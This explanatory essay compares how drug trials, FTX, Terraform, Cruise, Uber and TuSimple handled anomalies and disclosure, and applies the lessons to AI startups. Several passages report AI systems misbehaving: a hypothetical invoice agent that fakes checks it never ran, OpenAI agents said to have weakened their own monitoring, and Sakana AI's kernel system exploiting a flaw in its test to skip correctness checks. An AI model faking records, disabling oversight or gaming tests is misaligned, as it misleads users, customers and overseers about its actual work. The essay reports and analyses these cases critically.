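Drug companies may tell investors little, but clinical trials are good at catching anomalies. Before or soon after a trial starts, the company enters its plan in a public register, including the number of patients and the main outcome it will measure. The rules define an adverse event as any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it.

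In a hypothetical trial of a new painkiller, 500 patients take the drug and 500 take a placebo. One patient is hospitalized with liver damage, and nobody knows why.

1. The doctor tells the company immediately. A stay in hospital makes the event "serious", as would death or lasting disability, and the doctor must report it without waiting to learn the cause.
2. The company's medical staff judge whether the event was unexpected and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Liver damage like this is rare and often caused by drugs, so one case may be enough. A heart attack in a 75-year-old would usually mean little until the company had compared the two groups.
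3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the company has 15 days to tell the FDA and the other doctors in the trial. For an event that kills or threatens life, it must tell the FDA within 7 days. The report can describe the cause as unknown, and the company sends more details later.
4. A data monitoring committee looks at the whole trial. Its members are doctors and statisticians from outside the company, and they can see who got the drug when the company's own team usually cannot. Suppose they find seven cases of liver damage, six of them in patients on the drug. If the drug were harmless, a split that bad or worse would happen about 6% of the time. They might recommend monthly liver tests and let the trial continue, or advise the company to stop giving the drug.
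5. The company posts the trial's results on the public register. The standard deadline is one year, as *Tyrosine kinase inhibitors for chronic myeloid leukemia* notes, although extensions are possible.

The system has gaps. Many small trials have no monitoring committee, and the earliest trials of a drug generally don't have to go on the register. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on voluntary reports from patients and doctors. It now updates these reports daily, but Applied Clinical Trials (2025) cautions that they can be inaccurate. The most important gap for investors is that the 7-day and 15-day reports go to the regulator and the trial's doctors, not to them, so a company can follow every step and still write the sort of press release that Lurie and colleagues studied.

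### What AI startups could copy

Even if InvoiceCo's founders are honest, they need a way to prove that they ran no other tests, and registering a test in advance would provide one. At a fault rate of 0.6%, a company that ran three tests of 100 invoices each would have at least one test with no faults 91% of the time, and it could show investors only that one. If InvoiceCo first gave an outsider a dated plan with the number of runs and a definition of failure, the investor could see whether any results were missing. This would cost very little, and lawyers could write it into an investment contract.

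InvoiceCo's deadline for telling the board is similar to the rule that staff report a serious event before anyone agrees on its cause. An outside committee is harder to justify for a small startup, but one independent engineer with access to the raw results could do much of its work. The engineer should report to the whole board, since one who answers only to the founder could end up like the laboratory directors at Theranos.

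AI companies can repeat tests more easily than drug companies can. Engineers can run the same invoice through the same version of the agent 50 times to see how often it fails, but a doctor can't give the same patient the same drug 50 times to see how often it causes liver failure. However, a drug stays the same throughout its trial, while InvoiceCo may replace its underlying model within a month of getting the results. It would have to repeat at least part of the test after each change.

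The biggest difference from biotech is that it is often unclear what a correct result looks like for an AI model. A laboratory can compare a new blood test with an established method, which is how Pandori saw that the Edison was wrong. InvoiceCo has something similar, because its server logs record whether a check took place. Much model behaviour has no such reference. If an agent summarises a long contract and omits a clause, two good lawyers may disagree about whether the clause mattered. OpenAI had nothing to compare against when it tried to work out why its agents had weakened their monitoring. A founder with an anomaly of this kind can report how often it happened and under what conditions, but nobody can yet give investors the true error rate.

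## Crypto cases: FTX and Terraform

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, raised more than $2 billion before it collapsed in November 2022. Much of that money came from Silicon Valley's best-known funds, whereas venture firms had little to do with Theranos. FTX's investors failed to check what its founder told them. Terraform, which issued a coin meant to stay at one dollar, more closely resembles InvoiceCo. When the coin lost its one-dollar price in May 2021, a trading firm secretly propped it up, and Terraform presented the recovery as proof that the design worked.

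### What FTX's investors asked

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. Customers deposited money with FTX to trade, and Alameda secretly used about $8 billion of it. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX couldn't pay. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

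FTX's investors included Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, SoftBank and BlackRock, according to Aran and Packin. Less than two months before FTX collapsed, Sequoia published an admiring profile on its website that described one of the pitches. On a video call, during which Bankman-Fried was playing a video game, Sequoia's partners asked him about his long-term vision. He described an app in which people could do anything they liked with their money, and a partner typed "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" into the chat.

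Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm put $278 million into FTX, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he had worried about the lack of a proper board and about whether Alameda got special treatment on the exchange. Bankman-Fried resisted giving investors board seats and assured Huang that Alameda got no special treatment, and Paradigm invested anyway. In fact, FTX's software let Alameda run up debts that no other customer could.

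Huang asked the right question but accepted the founder's answer without checking it. He could have asked an engineer to show him a list of the accounts with special settings. A founder willing to lie might have doctored the list, but that takes more work, and usually more accomplices, than giving a reassuring answer.

An investor could also have tried the product, as Google's venture fund did with Theranos. In its early years, FTX had many customers wire their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them under the name North Dimension. An investor who opened an ordinary account and wired $100 might have wondered what that company was. Bankman-Fried could have truthfully replied that crypto exchanges had trouble getting bank accounts, but the investor would then have known that customers' money went to Alameda first.

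### What the bankruptcy revealed

John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, called it the worst case of his forty-year career. In his first declaration, he told the court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting and that managers had approved payments by posting emojis in an online chat. Investors could have found out about the missing board meetings by asking for minutes, which lawyers request in almost any due diligence. Aran and Packin add that FTX had inexperienced financial officers and that former team members had raised concerns about how it handled funds.

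The investors' best defence is that Bankman-Fried lied to them and that two accounting firms had audited FTX's companies. Sequoia wrote its $213.5 million investment down to zero and told its limited partners that it had checked the company rigorously. It later acknowledged that FTX had misled it, and promised to improve its due diligence.

Sequoia's letter to its limited partners also shows why a fund can absorb such a mistake. The fund that held most of the investment lost $150 million on FTX, or about 2% of its roughly $7.5 billion in gains elsewhere. FTX's customers had no such gains to cover their losses. Some of the later investors may have relied on other investors' due diligence.

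### A coin meant to hold its price

Do Kwon co-founded Terraform in 2018 and owned about 92% of its shares. Its main coin, UST, was meant to trade at $1 but had no dollars behind it. Anyone could swap one UST for $1 worth of new LUNA, a second coin that Terraform's software created for each swap. If UST fell to 95 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for $1 of LUNA and sell the LUNA for a profit of 5 cents. Each swap destroyed a UST, and the shrinking supply was supposed to push the price back up.

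This worked only while people wanted LUNA. Redeeming one UST creates a tenth of a LUNA when LUNA trades at $10, but ten LUNA when it trades at 10 cents, and selling those drives the price down further. Kwon knew about the danger from the beginning. In a January 2018 email quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Do Hyeong Kwon* (2025), he wrote that the stability of such coins "has not been proven" and that a market crash could break the link to the dollar.

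Terraform pitched a more cautious plan to its first investors than to later ones. In 2018, while raising two seed rounds, the company promised a cash reserve for emergencies and a second reserve of LUNA. When it sought a growth round in mid-2019, it removed the reserve from an otherwise similar slide and presented the swap as enough on its own. An investor who compared the two decks could have asked what Terraform had learned in a year that made the reserve unnecessary. New investors can easily get old pitch decks from earlier investors, and comparing them is one of the simplest checks they can make.

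### The rescue of May 2021

In May 2021, UST fell below 92 cents and LUNA lost about three-quarters of its peak value. All the LUNA in existence was then worth less than all the UST it was supposed to back. Rising fees also made the swap unprofitable after about $20 million of redemptions, or roughly 1% of the UST in circulation.

Kwon made an unwritten deal with Jump Trading, a large trading firm that already had the right to buy LUNA at around 40 cents. Jump would buy UST to push up its price, and Terraform would deliver the LUNA sooner. Jump authorised its traders to spend up to $100 million. For about half an hour on 23 May, it made more than 90% of the UST purchases in one major market, sometimes bidding above the going price. UST returned to about a dollar.

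| Date | What Terraform or Kwon said | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | The coin had been through about as intense a "stress test" as anyone could expect | Jump was buying UST under a secret deal |
| October 2021 | Kwon didn't think any of the firms that stabilised the price had a contract with Terraform | Jump had a written investment agreement and had promised by email in 2020 to help hold the price |
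| February 2022 | A new reserve fund would be "a further layer of support" | The swap had failed to restore the price on its own |
| April 2022 | "Terra passed the test" | A staff manual said that the trading firm "saved our ass" |

At the later civil trial, an expert for the SEC said that the coin would have permanently lost its link to the dollar without Jump's trading, according to Inner City Press' *Terraform Labs Crypto Trial*. The SEC was paying him $1,000 an hour to testify, but the staff manual, which Terraform's employees wrote long before anyone sued, also supports his conclusion.

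In May 2021, Terraform could have issued a short, honest statement that the price had fallen below its peg, that a trading firm had helped restore it, and that nobody had seen the swap restore the price unaided after such a fall. Investors would then have known why the company was building a reserve again.

### A year of growth, then collapse

Over the next year, the UST in circulation grew from about $2 billion to $18 billion, and LUNA's total value grew from about $5 billion to $29 billion. Prosecutors attribute much of this growth to Kwon's deceptions, but the interest paid on UST must have mattered too. Anchor, a lending service Terraform had launched, paid about 20% a year on UST deposits and held roughly 70% of all UST shortly before the crash. Many depositors would probably have deposited UST for the interest regardless of what they had heard about 2021.

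When UST lost its dollar peg again in May 2022, Terraform and its reserve fund spent heavily to defend it and failed. One of Jump's traders reminded colleagues that about $100 million had been enough in the "simpler times" of 2021. That sum was 5% of the UST in circulation then, and the same share a year later would have been $900 million. Investors lost more than $40 billion. If both coins had gone to zero in May 2021, the loss in market value would have been about $7 billion.

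### What Kwon admitted

The SEC sued Terraform and Kwon in February 2023. In April 2024, after a nine-day trial, a jury took less than two hours to find them liable for fraud (SEC, *Terraform and Kwon to Pay $4.5 Billion Following Fraud Verdict*, 2024). *A closer look at SEC's jury win in Terraform crypto fraud action* (Powell, 2024) explains that the jury found the false or misleading statements to be reckless or intentional. Terraform and Kwon agreed to pay more than $4.5 billion, but Terraform was already bankrupt, and the SEC spoke of returning only hundreds of millions to investors.

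In August 2025, Kwon pleaded guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud. He told the court that he had misled people about why the coin recovered in May 2021 by "failing to disclose a trading firm's role in restoring that peg", according to Finance Magnates' *Terraform Labs Founder Do Kwon Admits Guilt in $40B Crypto Fraud*. The plea doesn't prove every detail of the indictment, but it settles whether he misled people about the recovery.

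Prosecutors asked for 12 years in prison for Kwon. They argued that his lies had set off a chain of crises that included the fall of FTX (Bloomberg Law, *Do Kwon Should Get 12 Years for ‘Colossal’ Crypto Fraud, US Says*, 2025). The judge sentenced him to 15 years in December 2025.

Kwon's case illustrates the legal distinction between half-truths and silence. Everybody had seen the price fall and recover, so Terraform could hardly avoid the subject, and once it credited the software for the recovery, leaving out Jump made its account a half-truth. InvoiceCo's founders are under no such pressure to speak, because nobody outside the company saw the 6 runs.

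### Whether investors pay for backing a fraud

FTX's customers argued that some of its investors had aided the fraud. In February 2023, the law firm Robbins Geller filed a class action against Sequoia, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm. The suit accused the three firms of making misleading statements that drew customers to FTX and so raised the value of the firms' shares in the company. A later version of the complaint in *In re FTX Cryptocurrency Exchange Collapse Litigation*, filed in August 2025, listed eight American investment firms as defendants, including Tiger Global and Ribbit Capital.

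Such claims are hard to win, because plaintiffs generally have to show that the investor knew about the fraud. In May 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims against celebrities who advertised FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims*. Venture firms had far more access to the company than the celebrities did, so the ruling doesn't resolve the claims against them. But no court appears to have held a venture firm liable for backing FTX.

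The SEC also asked FTX's investors whether they had due diligence procedures and had followed them. Aran and Packin propose that the SEC issue non-binding guidance on due diligence and take action only in striking cases of fraud or gross negligence.

An investor that sells its stake before a company collapses may still have to return the money. Binance, a rival exchange, was an early shareholder of FTX and sold its stake back to the company in 2021. Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed* reports that a bankruptcy judge has let FTX's estate pursue a suit to recover the $1.76 billion that Binance received.

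Jump was in a very different position from Sequoia, because it knew how UST had recovered. Prosecutors put its profits from Terraform's coins at more than $1 billion, mostly from selling LUNA it had acquired cheaply, and over 90% of the LUNA profits came in the year after the rescue. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Orders Tai Mo Shan to Pay $123 Million* reports the penalty for a Jump subsidiary that the SEC found had negligently misled investors. The penalty was at most 12 cents for each dollar of profit. Private claims could increase what Jump pays. Terraform's bankruptcy administrator is suing Jump for $4 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Jump Trading Faces 4 Billion Dollar Lawsuit Over Terra Collapse*, and investors have brought a class action.

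Jump got into trouble for trading in a way that misled other buyers. Knowledge alone would not have done that, so the case gives funds little reason to avoid asking about anomalies. A fund that hears about InvoiceCo's 6 runs and declines to invest, or invests after the company has disclosed them, takes little legal risk. An existing investor who knows about the runs and recommends the agent to a new fund as completely reliable would be much closer to Jump's position.

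### How far the comparison applies to AI startups

InvoiceCo's founders haven't lied to anyone or taken customers' deposits, so FTX is useful mainly as a warning to their investor. Terraform's investors mostly bought or borrowed coins instead of shares, and presumably few of them had the board seats and information rights that come with an ordinary venture round. The case is therefore weak evidence about venture contracts, but better evidence about how a company can turn a bad result into a selling point.

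An AI startup could do this without meaning to. Suppose a customer tries InvoiceCo's agent on 2,000 invoices, and an engineer watches the server logs and reruns any check the agent skips. At the test rate, the agent would skip about 12. The customer would see 2,000 checked invoices, and the founders could tell investors that the pilot went perfectly. As with the coin, somebody intervened during the test, so investors would learn very little from it about how the agent works alone. When founders report a successful pilot, investors should ask who, if anyone, was helping the agent.

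The earlier calculation, in which a founder who knows that a fault is serious does better to disclose it, assumed that engineers could repair the fault after disclosure. Kwon seems to have known that Terraform's fault was serious, since he told an employee that the company might have been finished without Jump. But a coin depends on confidence, and admitting that the swap had failed might have started the run he feared. InvoiceCo's customers have less reason to leave just because others do, so its founders can be more open. If the agent has learned to fake checks and nobody knows how to train it to stop, they will be closer to Kwon's position and more tempted to stay quiet.

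Growth makes a hidden fault more expensive in either business. InvoiceCo's false records could cost customers up to $250,000 a month. If the new money helped the company grow ninefold, as UST did, and the fault remained, the cost could reach $2.25 million a month.

The FTX and Terraform cases are well documented because they ended in court. A company that covered up a similar failure and quietly fixed it would have left no court record, so these cases probably make concealment look more ruinous for founders than it usually is.

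## Autonomous vehicle cases: Cruise, Uber and TuSimple

Terraform could credit its software with the coin's recovery because outsiders couldn't see who was buying. Car crashes on city streets are easier for outsiders to learn about because there are witnesses, cameras and police reports. Even so, Cruise, a self-driving taxi company in San Francisco, left California's vehicle regulator unaware of the worst part of a crash that more than 100 of its employees knew about. General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of Cruise. Uber and TuSimple also had serious crashes while preparing to list their shares or soon after listing them.

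### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people about what Cruise did next. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to, instead of staying where it was. According to Exponent, a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but an attentive one would not have driven on.

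Cruise employees learned of the dragging overnight. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and his photographs were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody got an alert about it for four hours. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in an online channel with 77 employees that the car had moved again after the collision. When asked whether the pedestrian was underneath, he said he believed so.

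At 6:25 a.m. the chief operating officer, Gil West, told six senior colleagues, including the co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that the car had moved one or two lengths. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the report, which reproduce many of the internal messages, Vogt replied by suggesting that they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". Twenty minutes later the senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's press statement.

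### What Cruise told each audience

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A video that ended before the dragging, and a statement that the car stopped immediately after impact | From a local politician, in a Forbes article on 6 October |
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a bad connection | An adviser noticed the car move again, according to Cruise, but did not ask about dragging |
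| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | Part of the full video, over a bad connection | From a copy of the video that Cruise sent the same afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, over a bad connection; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | From another government agency |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise supplied the full video on 19 October |
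| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without technical problems | They saw it and asked |

Cruise planned to play the video and answer questions. In notes from the meeting before the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an explanation ready. But the video kept freezing on his home connection, and he paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise's staff didn't bring up the movement because nobody asked about it.

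The DMV briefing an hour later went much the same way. Afterwards the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had noticed the car moving. Other employees were relieved, and one interviewee recalled hearing that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

Cruise's communications staff did not know the line about an immediate stop was wrong when they drafted it. But they kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior members of the team had learned the truth. The head of communications argued that the company had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press". In securities law terms, the line was a false statement rather than a half-truth.

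Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written report within a day, and it left the first draft to a paralegal who said he hadn't heard about the dragging. Lawyers changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody added that the car had dragged her 20 feet. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "unfortunately no", referring to her medical condition, but the paralegal thought this meant there was no news at all and reported no updates.

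### What reached the board and General Motors

GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, so the founders did not control it. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired the board, according to *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024). Cruise regularly reported major incidents to the board and to GM managers, and one former employee described some form of daily contact with GM. In principle, these directors were much better placed to hear bad news than the outside directors of a typical startup.

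It is unclear whether they heard about the dragging in October. Quinn Emanuel addressed its report to the boards of Cruise and its GM parent companies, but The Autopian points out that the report contains little about what Cruise's leaders told their own directors. On 24 October, Barra talked about Cruise's expansion on an earnings call, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same day. The first clear sign of GM's influence came around 1 November, when the company pressed Cruise to be more thorough in its 30-day report to NHTSA. One of Cruise's lawyers thought the dragging could be left for a separate recall notice. After more urging from GM, Cruise added that the car had pulled "the individual forward".

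GM, the majority owner, improved disclosure once it got involved, a month after the crash. A board controlled by investors can insist on candour, but it has to ask early enough, and the report doesn't show GM asking in the first three weeks.

### What Quinn Emanuel concluded about intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it for city officials that afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have shown it to agencies that talk to one another.

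People have misread this conclusion. Luu read five news stories about the report and judged that four were probably written by people who hadn't read it. Quinn Emanuel still blamed Cruise for poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Nobody could establish what the DMV saw, so the report did not find that Cruise showed everyone the whole video. The bad internet connection doesn't excuse the company either. Quinn Emanuel called the argument over the video "beside the point", because Cruise should have told regulators about the dragging in words. But the report also doesn't support the claim that executives knew about the dragging on the night of the crash and planned a cover-up.

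The inquiry also had limits. Cruise paid for it (Fortune, 2024), and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators who said they had been misled. The firm also left it to others to assess the safety of the cars.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted more than its lawyers had found. It accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the crash investigation, in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. The charge rested on the written one-day report, according to the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

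Quinn Emanuel's findings and Cruise's admission to prosecutors conflict less than they seem to. Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report limits the finding on intent to the spoken briefings of 3 October, though the report's wording is broader. Quinn Emanuel saw carelessness and a misunderstanding of the rules in Cruise's written report, whereas prosecutors got the company to admit intent. A company has good reasons to accept a prosecutor's wording to avoid a trial, and the announcement does not specify whose intent it was. But one of the lawyers who approved the draft of the written report had called the car's movement the biggest issue that same morning, so ignorance can't fully explain the omission.

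### The cost to Cruise

Cruise paid $500,000 under this agreement and a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. It also proposed to pay $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, bringing the total to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $728 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Just Auto, or nearly $8 million a day, so the total equalled between six and seven hours of losses. The injured woman received between $8 million and $12 million, Mathews reports.

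Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, and about 900 people lost their jobs. GM offered employees who had been paid partly in shares $11 to $12 per share, when the shares had been worth about $25 shortly before.

In March 2024, GM was considering bringing more outside capital into Cruise (Mathews, 2024). That December, it stopped funding the robotaxi business. According to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*, GM had talked to potential investors but decided that the business would need too much time and money beyond the $10 billion already spent. The crash was therefore only part of the reason for the closure. A company with the same losses and a clean record could have shown potential buyers cars on the road, but it might still have struggled to find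 a buyer.

### Uber: a warning five days before a death

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018 to warn them about the test cars before the harm occurred. The Information, a technology news site, published details that December. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", and that some of the people supervising the cars were poorly trained. He recommended cutting the fleet sharply and putting two people back in each car.

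On 18 March, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The one person supervising the car was watching a television show on a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her path. It could not classify someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. The board named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak safety culture as contributing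 factors.

In his email, Miller reported a pattern of small collisions with several possible causes, which is roughly what a safety anomaly looks like before anyone investigates it. He didn't predict the crash in detail. Five days was very little time to act, and Uber might not have prevented the crash even if it had taken him seriously, but it could have grounded part of the fleet in an afternoon.

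Investors kept funding Uber after the death. Toyota invested $500 million in August 2018. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion, and Uber listed its shares three weeks later. By then the death was known around the world, the prospectus mentioned it, and Miller's email had been in the news for four months. This might somewhat reassure a founder who fears that any bad news will end a round, but Uber was a huge company with strategic partners, and a startup that depends on one lead investor has less leeway. The 2019 investors also committed their money seven months before the safety board explained what had gone wrong.

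### TuSimple: a two-and-a-half-minute-old command

TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, listed on Nasdaq in April 2021 and raised more than $1 billion. On 6 April 2022, one of its trucks suddenly turned left on a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A driver and an engineer were on board, and nobody was badly hurt.

The Wall Street Journal, which had obtained an internal report, wrote that August that the truck had carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old. At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers 2.7 miles in that time. TuSimple attributed the crash to human error, because the people in the cab had tried to engage the system without restarting it properly. Autonomous-driving researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this explanation was wrong, because a safe system should refuse to engage in that state and should ignore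 a command even a fraction of a second old.

The researchers have the better argument. Somebody in the cab did make a mistake, so the company's explanation may have been accurate but incomplete. Drivers will make such mistakes, and the software let this one steer the truck. Calling it "human error" also suggests that the product works. InvoiceCo could likewise blame human error for its 6 false records if an engineer had set a timeout too low, but investors would still need to know why the agent recorded a check when the lookup failed.

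Federal truck safety officials opened an investigation. Other federal authorities, including the FBI and the SEC, examined TuSimple's dealings with Hydron, a Chinese-backed startup, and the board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, that October. Hou denied wrongdoing. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $189 million to settle a shareholder class action alleging that it had exaggerated its safety and concealed its ties to Hydron. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the settlement was for the safety claims.

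Even so, TuSimple's settlement was about 90 times Cruise's fines, though its crash did far less damage. TuSimple's investors could sue together over a fall in the share price because the shares traded publicly. Pollman points out that buyers of shares in private companies seldom can.

### How far money explains the silence

There is decent evidence that all three companies were in a hurry, but much weaker evidence that financing caused anyone to withhold bad news.

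| Company | Position at the time | Pressure that sources document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Owned mostly by GM, with outside investors such as Honda and Microsoft | A revenue target of $150 million a year, a race with its rival Waymo, and talks with the DMV about a larger fleet | That a need for new money led staff to leave out the dragging |
| Uber | Private, with a listing planned for 2019 | A goal of a driverless service by the end of 2018, and a demonstration ride planned for the new chief executive | That the listing affected how managers treated Miller's email |
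| TuSimple | Listed a year earlier | Former employees' accounts of a rush to get driverless trucks to market | That the share price influenced its explanation |

Just Auto reports that Cruise had enough cash on 30 September 2023 to last about nine months. Barra had assured investors that there were plans to fund Cruise's expansion. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet, and that visit became part of the briefing on the crash. But the messages Quinn Emanuel quotes are about hostile headlines and enemies in city politics, not investors.

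Most of the evidence on launch decisions comes from anonymous sources. The Star's *Barra confronts a litany of GM hurdles* (2023), a Bloomberg report, cites insiders who said Vogt had relaxed the safety reviews Cruise held before each expansion, in which about a dozen measures were supposed to be "green". When cars occasionally drove through caution tape, they said, he decided this was tolerable if it didn't happen often. One of Mathews's sources said Vogt made deployment decisions "on the fly at night", but another described thorough testing before the 2022 launch. Within a week of Herzberg's death, the New York Times reported Uber's launch goal and planned demonstration.

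Launch dates and competition seem to affect what companies disclose, whoever funds them. Cruise's omissions happened even though its money came mainly from a carmaker with a century of experience in product recalls. These cases are therefore not evidence about venture funds in particular.

### When crash reports became compulsory

Before 2021, federal officials mostly relied on self-driving companies to volunteer safety information. Companies could publish a safety self-assessment and chose what to include. The public learned only from the Tempe investigation that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. That is more reassuring than Miller's figure, presumably because his email also counted minor damage and incidents with a human driving.

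In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing general order requiring companies to report crashes involving fully automated vehicles or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had to report serious crashes within one calendar day of receiving notice of them (American Association for Justice, *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order*, 2024). For automated vehicles, the order covered crashes that caused injury or property damage if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

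The first results came out in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 in Teslas, and another 130 involving automated vehicles. Nobody had published such a count before. TuSimple's crash also became public through this order, two months before the newspaper explained it. The figures can't show which system is safest, because companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, and a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data automatically will hear about more of its crashes.

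Cruise's compulsory report was incomplete, but because the order asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", prosecutors could charge the omission as a false record. Private funding rounds have no equivalent form, and a founder who says nothing about a subject generally commits no fraud. The consent order also led Cruise to recheck its earlier crash reports and amend four of them to add details about how its software had behaved.

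Reporting rules can also have gaps. California required a written account of collisions involving autonomous vehicles, but Cruise concluded that the rule covered only cars operating under a testing permit. The company filed no account because its taxi was operating under a commercial permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, companies had to report less about collisions once their cars were carrying paying passengers.

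NHTSA relaxed the federal order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and the order no longer covers crashes with minor damage or certain driver-assistance crashes. The longer deadline is defensible, since a paralegal with five days might have found out about the dragging, but it would also have let Cruise file its first report after the Forbes article appeared.

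### From crashes to model anomalies

A crash happens at a known time and place, and somebody usually calls the police, so the order could set a deadline and Cruise's omission lasted days rather than years. The reporting period for the 6 false records at InvoiceCo has no obvious start. It could begin when the test ran, when a tester noticed the mismatch, or when engineers ruled out a harmless cause, and a company that wanted to delay would choose the last. A reporting rule would have to start from something simpler, such as the first log entry.

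The order also works because its triggers, such as an air bag inflating, require little judgement. A few AI anomalies have similarly clear markers, such as an agent recording a check that has no matching entry in the server log, or switching off its own monitor. Many others have no such marker. If an agent gives slightly worse advice to some customers than to others, no single answer reveals the problem.

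Outsiders also shared information about Cruise with each other. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and a city politician told a reporter about it. Investors considering the same startup seldom share what they've been told, so a founder can give each of them a different account with less risk of discovery.

A startup could easily copy Cruise's method of disclosure in a funding round by putting its test logs in a data room and waiting for questions. The city officials noticed the dragging because they had a short video that played properly. An investor with a folder of logs is closer to the DMV's position, and would need the founders to say in one sentence what the logs contain.

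It can be hard to estimate how often even a well-documented event will happen again. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and it was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But with one event in five million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The car mistook the direction of the impact, a fault that might have shown up earlier in harmless bumps if somebody had been looking for it.

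A former executive in the industry told Luu that companies that handle a steady stream of small incidents get good at it, but "you get terrible at incidents if you can cover up the small ones". Luu thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies, where nobody would have commissioned such a report. If that is right, an AI startup that has never had to explain a small anomaly to an outsider is likely to do worse than Cruise when it has to explain a large one.

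## What AI companies have disclosed about their own models

Outsiders rarely see an AI model behave oddly during development. They learn about it if the developer tells them or publishes something they can test. Both happened in 2025 and 2026, and AI companies were mostly quickest to explain what had happened when outsiders already knew something was wrong.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-up

Sakana AI is a Japanese startup backed by venture funds and the chipmaker Nvidia. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system's kernels did the same work 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train, so a real hundredfold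 gain would have been extremely valuable.

Users of the social network X soon found that the system slowed training. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that another user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test, which in a number of cases let it skip the check for correct answers. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results", which should have made the company stop and think.

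Sakana published a postmortem that Friday, the same week as the claim. The company admitted that the system had found a way to cheat, apologised to readers for the oversight, tightened the test and promised to revise its paper.

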